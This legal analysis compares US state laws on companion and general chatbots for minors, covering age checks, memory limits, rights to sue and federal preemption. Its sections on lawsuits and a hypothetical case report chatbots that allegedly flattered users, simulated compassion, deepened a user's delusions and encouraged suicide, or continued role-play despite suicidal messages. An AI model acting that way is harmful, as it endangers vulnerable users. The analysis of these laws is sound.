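Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027, about two months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to any generative AI that people can address in ordinary language and that keeps adapting its replies to what they type or say. This definition covers almost every modern chatbot, whether or not it simulates a relationship. The law exempts chatbots used for customer service, efficiency, or research or technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics. Article 48 plainly covers ChatGPT, whose status under Article 47 is debatable.

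The law has no "reasonable measures" standard. It prohibits providing an unsafe feature, and a feature is unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" during an interaction. An operator could argue that a single unexpected reply is a malfunction, not one of the "design features" that the law bans. If courts reject that argument, an operator would violate the law if its chatbot told a child even once that it was sad, no matter how well the operator had tested it.

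The bill's Article 48 defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. On its own, this definition seems to reward operators for not knowing users' ages, as SB 243 does. But an operator may provide unsafe features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine that. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business lobby's memo against the bill, calls these two standards conflicting, though they can probably work together. An operator that never checks users' ages would fail the second condition, while one that checks properly and mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult would lack actual knowledge and be protected.

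The approved methods come from New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, whose rules take effect on 25 January 2027. For the 24 days before that, Article 48 sets its own requirements. An operator must offer more than one method of age assurance, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

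NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued on 23 November to block the SAFE for Kids rules, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). If NetChoice wins, chatbot operators may still have to check ages, because the fallback applies whenever those rules are not in effect. Operators can avoid the checks by removing the unsafe features for everyone.

### From precaution to prohibition, and the case of a tutor

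Other states' standards fall at different points between California's and New York's. Colorado's standard is "reasonable measures", so an operator there can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent harm. The state's attorney general has proposed rules on what the phrase means. Connecticut's test is whether it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" harm, which is closer to the bill Newsom vetoed. This test is harder to satisfy than Colorado's, because a chatbot may be foreseeably capable of a harmful reply even if its operator has taken sensible precautions.

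The choice of standard matters for a chatbot that tutors a 13-year-old in maths, praises her and remembers last week's lesson. In California the law applies only if the tutor is friendly enough to be a companion chatbot. Even then, it can praise good work, because the rule covers praise "disproportionate to the context". By default, the tutor cannot use earlier conversations, although the definition excludes information needed to "enable user preferences", including educational settings. That exclusion probably covers the pupil's chosen level, but it may not cover her trouble with fractions last Tuesday. Her parent can allow the tutor to use both by turning memory on.

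In New York the tutor is almost certainly covered, because Article 48 has no exemption for education, and its exemption for research or technical assistance doesn't apply to a tutor that can discuss other topics. The tutor should be safe saying "Your second step is correct", but "I think you did a great job", an example from the Business Council's memo, may not be safe because it resembles a personal opinion. The law may also stop the tutor from presenting itself as *her tutor*, since that implies a professional relationship or an authority role. New York is more lenient than California about letting the tutor remember the lesson. Its limit, which parents cannot waive, covers health, well-being and "matters personal to the user". That last category probably doesn't include fractions, but it would include her fear of exams.

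### Objections

The Business Council argues that Article 48 would take useful tools from minors, and that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most. Its memo addresses an earlier version of the bill. The enacted text omits the ban on first-person pronouns that the Council criticized, but it keeps the broad definition and has no educational exemption. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, also finds several categories vague. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

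Supporters reply that a narrow definition would miss the danger. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* points out that more young people use general chatbots than companions, and that pupils who move from homework to personal matters tend to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend. This is a good reason to cover homework tools, but not to bar tutors from ever offering an opinion about an essay. California's test of proportion handles such cases better.

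Trade associations found the duties in California's AB 2023 overly prescriptive, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought they did not go far enough, according to a State Assembly analysis. At the time of the analysis, the bill's amendments matched those to SB 1119.

Age checks also affect adults, who may not want to scan their face or passport before discussing depression or an abusive marriage. Stored scans are also a target for thieves. To reduce these risks, California uses a device signal that reveals only an age bracket, and New York requires operators to delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. These safeguards address much of the objection if companies follow them, but users cannot easily verify that they do.

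Isolated teenagers could lose something they value. Common Sense Media reports that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions in 2025, and that a third found the conversations as satisfying as those with real-life friends. The group presents the second figure as a warning, but it could also reflect a benefit for teenagers with few friends or hostile parents. Under Adam's Law those teenagers can still talk to a companion for two hours a day, though only a parent can extend the time. Hochul takes a harder line. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that she promised minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends". At the signing she described a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, about his plans to harm himself.

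New York's memory ban fits badly with that aim. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday and from asking her, unprompted, how she feels. Article 47's crisis protocol still applies, but it could use only what she typed that day. California's definition of memory avoids the problem by excluding information necessary for the child's safety. New York's attorney general could try to fix this through regulations, although the statute contains no safety exception.

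The First Amendment objection is strongest against New York's bans on opinions and flattery, because they depend on what the chatbot expresses. Judge Conway left open in *Garcia* whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is not, most of this objection disappears. Nobody appears to have challenged a chatbot law in court yet, so the closest precedents involve other products. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld age checks that Texas required of pornographic websites. *Paxton* should help states defend age checks for sexual content, but it offers less support for requiring them before a chatbot can give an opinion on a novel.

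Disclosure duties also raise compelled speech issues. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* and *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* report that NetChoice is challenging mental health warnings on social media in New York and California. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado. Notices that a chatbot is not human are easier to defend because they state a plain fact about the product, whereas the effect of social media on mental health is disputed. Both Adam's Law and Article 48 have severability clauses, so a court could strike down New York's rule on opinions and leave its ban on promoting suicide in force.

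## Who can sue, and what they must prove

SB 243 relies mainly on injured users to enforce it. Its private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state. Under the text published by the California Legislature, a successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 is statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size.

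The statute does not name a public enforcer, but prosecutors can probably still act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

### Injury, counting and causation under SB 243

SB 243 requires a plaintiff to have suffered "injury in fact" as a result of a violation, but doesn't define the phrase. In federal law on who may sue, where the phrase comes from, it means a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally, not merely a broken rule. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show both an injury in fact and a loss of money or property. SB 243 doesn't require the second, so self-harm or a psychiatric illness should qualify even if it cost the victim nothing. It is less clear whether months of dependence on a chatbot or embarrassment at having confided in one would count.

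The statute also does not specify how to count violations. If an operator has no crisis protocol, a court could find one violation in total, one for each user, or one for each conversation that took place while the protocol was missing. For a user who had 200 conversations, the minimum award could be $1,000 or $200,000. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, an earlier draft of Adam's Law counted each missed AI notice to a child as a separate violation. The final text dropped that rule, and SB 243 never had one.

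Causation may be the hardest part to prove when the violation is a missing notice. Suppose a man spends his savings on virtual gifts for a chatbot whose operator never disclosed that it was software. The missing notice clearly mattered if he thought he was courting a woman, but a notice would probably have changed nothing if he already knew he was talking to software. The $1,000 minimum spares him from proving the size of his loss, but he still has to show that the violation injured him.

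### The narrower suit under Adam's Law

Adam's Law gives operators many more duties toward children but makes it harder for families to sue over them. A child, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, must show "actual harm". Physical injury has no threshold, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". California courts generally understand that term as distress that a reasonable person could not cope with. The law sets no minimum award.

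Families can sue under Adam's Law only over the duties in section 21812(d)(1) to (5): the crisis protocol, usage reminders and similar safeguards, the default settings, the AI notice, and the measures against harmful outputs. These duties begin on 1 July 2027, so families cannot sue under the law before then. They cannot sue under it over an operator's failure to check ages, sale of a child's data or failure to carry out an audit. They also cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to get around these limits, because Adam's Law bars other private claims based on violations of its provisions.

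What a child must prove under the two Californian laws will therefore depend on which safeguard was missing. In 2026, a minor injured because a chatbot gave no break reminder could claim at least $1,000 under SB 243. Adam's Law removes that duty, and from July 2027 a child injured because a chatbot gave no usage reminder must meet the stricter test. But SB 243's crisis protocol protects users of all ages, so a child injured because there was no protocol can still claim at least $1,000.

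The limits will prevent class actions by users with trivial complaints, but they will also prevent suits by some families with genuine complaints, since proving serious distress usually takes expert witnesses and money. The earlier draft expressly allowed punitive damages, which might have made more of these cases worth bringing, but the final law does not mention them.

The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers have broader powers, and can enforce all of Adam's Law without proving that a child suffered actual harm. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Only the attorney general can ask for an injunction. The statute sets no civil penalty for blameless violations, so an operator that breaks a rule despite taking reasonable care should owe none.

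### New York, Oregon and Washington

The enforcement provision of New York's Article 47, New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), authorizes only the attorney general to sue, although some websites report that users can. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a state suicide prevention fund. New York courts sometimes infer a private right of action that a statute does not mention, but they are reluctant to do so when legislators have chosen another enforcer.

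Article 48 also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, although BillTrack50 describes an earlier version that would have let individuals sue. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the version that became law, allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also seek damages, restitution, the operator's profits, and a court order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An operator cannot use its terms of service to escape liability. Courts must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

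Oregon leaves enforcement entirely to users. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the state's attorney general cannot enforce the act. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, much as in California.

Washington does not provide statutory damages, as LexBlog reports. It treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue if they are injured in their "business or property". Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) attributes statutory damages to California and Washington, probably by mistake, since the statutes provide them in California and Oregon.

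That phrase rules out most of the injuries that led to the chatbot laws. In *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, a Washington Supreme Court case about a misleading discount on $6 leggings, Justice Gordon McCloud (2026) wrote that only economic losses count, not personal injury or mental distress. A father who paid for a chatbot falsely advertised as having a crisis protocol might recover part of his subscription, but he could not use the act to recover for his daughter's suicide attempt. The attorney general, as Gordon McCloud notes, does not have to prove injury or causation.

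| Law | Who can sue | What a private plaintiff must show | Main financial remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injured person | Injury in fact caused by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Adam's Law | Injured child, or parent on the child's behalf; public prosecutors | Actual harm caused by a breach of certain duties | Actual damages for the child; penalties of $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation |
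| New York Article 47 | Attorney general | No private suit | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York Article 48 | Attorney general | No private suit | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, restitution and profits |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured individual | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington HB 2225 | Person with an economic loss; attorney general | Injury to business or property | Actual damages, which a court may triple within limits |

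Under Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, the limit on the increase is $25,000.

### One injury, several claims

A hypothetical case shows how these laws work together. In August 2027, a software update disables the crisis protocol of a companion app in California. The operator does not notice for 60 days. During that time, a 15-year-old girl repeatedly tells her chatbot that she wants to die, and the chatbot continues the role-play. She injures herself but survives, and her hospital bills total $40,000.

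Under SB 243, the operator might argue that it "maintained" a protocol because the document was on its website, but that argument is weak because the protocol did not work for two months. Her injury is obvious, but she would still have to show that a referral would probably have made a difference. The chat logs could help, for instance if they show that she asked the chatbot whom she could call. Her actual damages are at least $40,000, so the statutory minimum would matter only if a court counted more than 40 violations.

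Adam's Law gives her a second claim over the crisis protocol, though she could not recover the same losses twice. The operator must refer her to a crisis service even if it does not "determine" that a threat is imminent. Its duty to alert a parent or connect her directly to a helpline depends on that determination, so it may not arise if the operator has no working detection. She could also sue if the chatbot had encouraged her to hide their conversations, although the operator could respond that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

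She could also sue for negligence. Both Californian statutes make their duties cumulative to those under other law, so neither replaces this claim. She would have to persuade the court that the operator owed her a duty of care, and California's general rule that people must use ordinary care in their own activities gives her a good start. She could then use negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to use due care if four things are true:

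1. The defendant violated a statute or regulation. Here, the operator ran a companion chatbot without a working protocol.
2. The violation caused the injury. She needs the same evidence about the missing referral as she does under SB 243.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that the statute was meant to prevent. Self-harm after a chatbot ignores suicidal messages is clearly such an event.
4. The victim belongs to the group that the statute was meant to protect. A user who expresses suicidal thoughts is exactly the person for whom legislators required the protocol.

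The jury usually decides the first two points and the judge the last two. The operator can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to comply would have done. Careful testing before the update would help show this, but two months without a check would not. Despite the presumption, a chatbot operator can still argue that it owed no duty of care, because California appeals courts have generally held that section 669 sets the standard of care and does not create the duty itself.

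Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that, since 1 January 2026, defendants in California cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A chatbot operator therefore could not use this defense, but it could still dispute causation and foreseeability.

If the girl lived in New York and the app met Article 47's definition, the attorney general could seek up to $900,000 for the 60 days. Article 48 would apply only if the chatbot had done one of the twelve things it bans, such as promoting self-harm. Failing to refer a user to a crisis service is not among them. The girl herself cannot sue under Article 47 and would need an ordinary claim, such as negligence. She could try to use a breach of Article 47 to prove negligence, because New York courts generally treat the breach of a state statute that sets a specific safety duty as negligence in itself.

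Suppose the failure affected 1,000 Californian children. The maximum penalty under Adam's Law would be $5 million if the violation was negligent ($5,000 per child) and $15 million if it was intentional ($15,000 per child). These limits apply to each violation, so if the same update had also switched off the children's time limits, the maximums would double to $10 million and $30 million. The statute does not define "affected", so a prosecutor would probably count every child who used the app during those 60 days, while the operator would count only those who needed the protocol. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $15 million penalty would be 3 percent of that.

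### Compliance as evidence of due care

Neither Californian law makes compliance a defence to negligence, but operators will cite it as evidence of due care. They can argue that legislators heard from doctors, parents and engineers before choosing these precautions, and that a jury looking back at one tragedy is poorly equipped to demand more. Courts usually let juries consider compliance with a safety statute but do not treat it as conclusive.

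How much weight compliance with SB 243 deserves as evidence of reasonable care depends on the precaution in dispute. An operator that gave a suicidal user the right hotline number at the right moment has a good defense to a claim that it should have given a different number. Its defense is much weaker if the user replied that he would not call and the chatbot returned to its role-play. SB 243 doesn't specify what should happen after such a reply, so compliance is poor evidence that the operator handled it carefully.

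### Suits under the new laws, and suits without them

No court appears to have ruled on SB 243's private right of action, and no suit relying on it has come to public attention. The law took effect after the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but newer cases could test it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a San Francisco suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

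States have mostly sued under older laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled consumers about the product's safety. Levy reports that the suits rely on state consumer-protection law. The chatbot laws of Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had not yet taken effect when the suits were filed.

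OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. The same article reports that Florida had already sued the company in June and that dozens of private suits are pending.

Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, filed in January 2026, also relies on consumer-protection law. The company's bankruptcy should not stop that case, although bankruptcy normally pauses private suits. Federal law generally lets states keep enforcing their consumer laws against a bankrupt company but restricts their ability to collect money.

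A consumer-protection claim suits a state well because the state can focus on what a company told the public and doesn't have to prove what caused one teenager's death. States have also won large sums this way. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts their winnings from Meta at $942 million and reports that Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But a general ban on deception doesn't specify what an operator must build. A company that openly admitted it had no crisis protocol would be harder to sue for deception, though it would plainly be in breach of SB 243.

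### Federal threats to enforcement

Operators may argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, blocks some of these claims. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a social network from most liability for its users' posts. Meta, TikTok and Google are invoking it against California's new restrictions on social media feeds for teenagers, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

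The Section 230 defense is weaker for chatbots because the operator's own system composes the reply, and the statute does not protect a company for content it helped create. An operator could respond that a user wrote the prompt and, on Character.AI, often the character too. That might protect it for a character description a user posted, but it's hard to see how it covers sentences no user wrote. The defense is weaker still against duties such as showing a notice or limiting a child's session, because these concern the operator's own conduct.

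President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override (preempt) many state AI rules but spare child-safety laws. That exception would help Adam's Law and Article 48 more than the protections for adults in SB 243 and Article 47.

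Congress could displace the state laws directly. The best-known federal bill on companion chatbots is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require age verification and ban AI companions for minors, making it much stricter than Adam's Law. There is no sign that it had become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A federal law could weaken state enforcement if it barred states from adding their own requirements, but it could instead set a minimum and let them go further.

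The case for one national rule is strongest where state laws conflict for no good reason. The same maths tutor may need different memory settings in California and New York, and OpenAI can more easily afford to build both than a small company can. A national rule would also protect children in the 38 states that had no companion chatbot law in September 2026.

One argument for letting states differ is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. California will limit children's time with companion chatbots while New York restricts what chatbots may say to them, and researchers could compare the results. Justine Gluck told Levy that either approach could become a model for other states. But the comparison will be useful only if somebody measures how children fare, which the referral counts that operators must publish won't show. A federal minimum with common definitions and comparable data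 would keep most of the benefit of state experiments and cost operators less. Preemption without a replacement would be worse than either system, because injured users would have to rely again on the negligence law that *Garcia* left unsettled.
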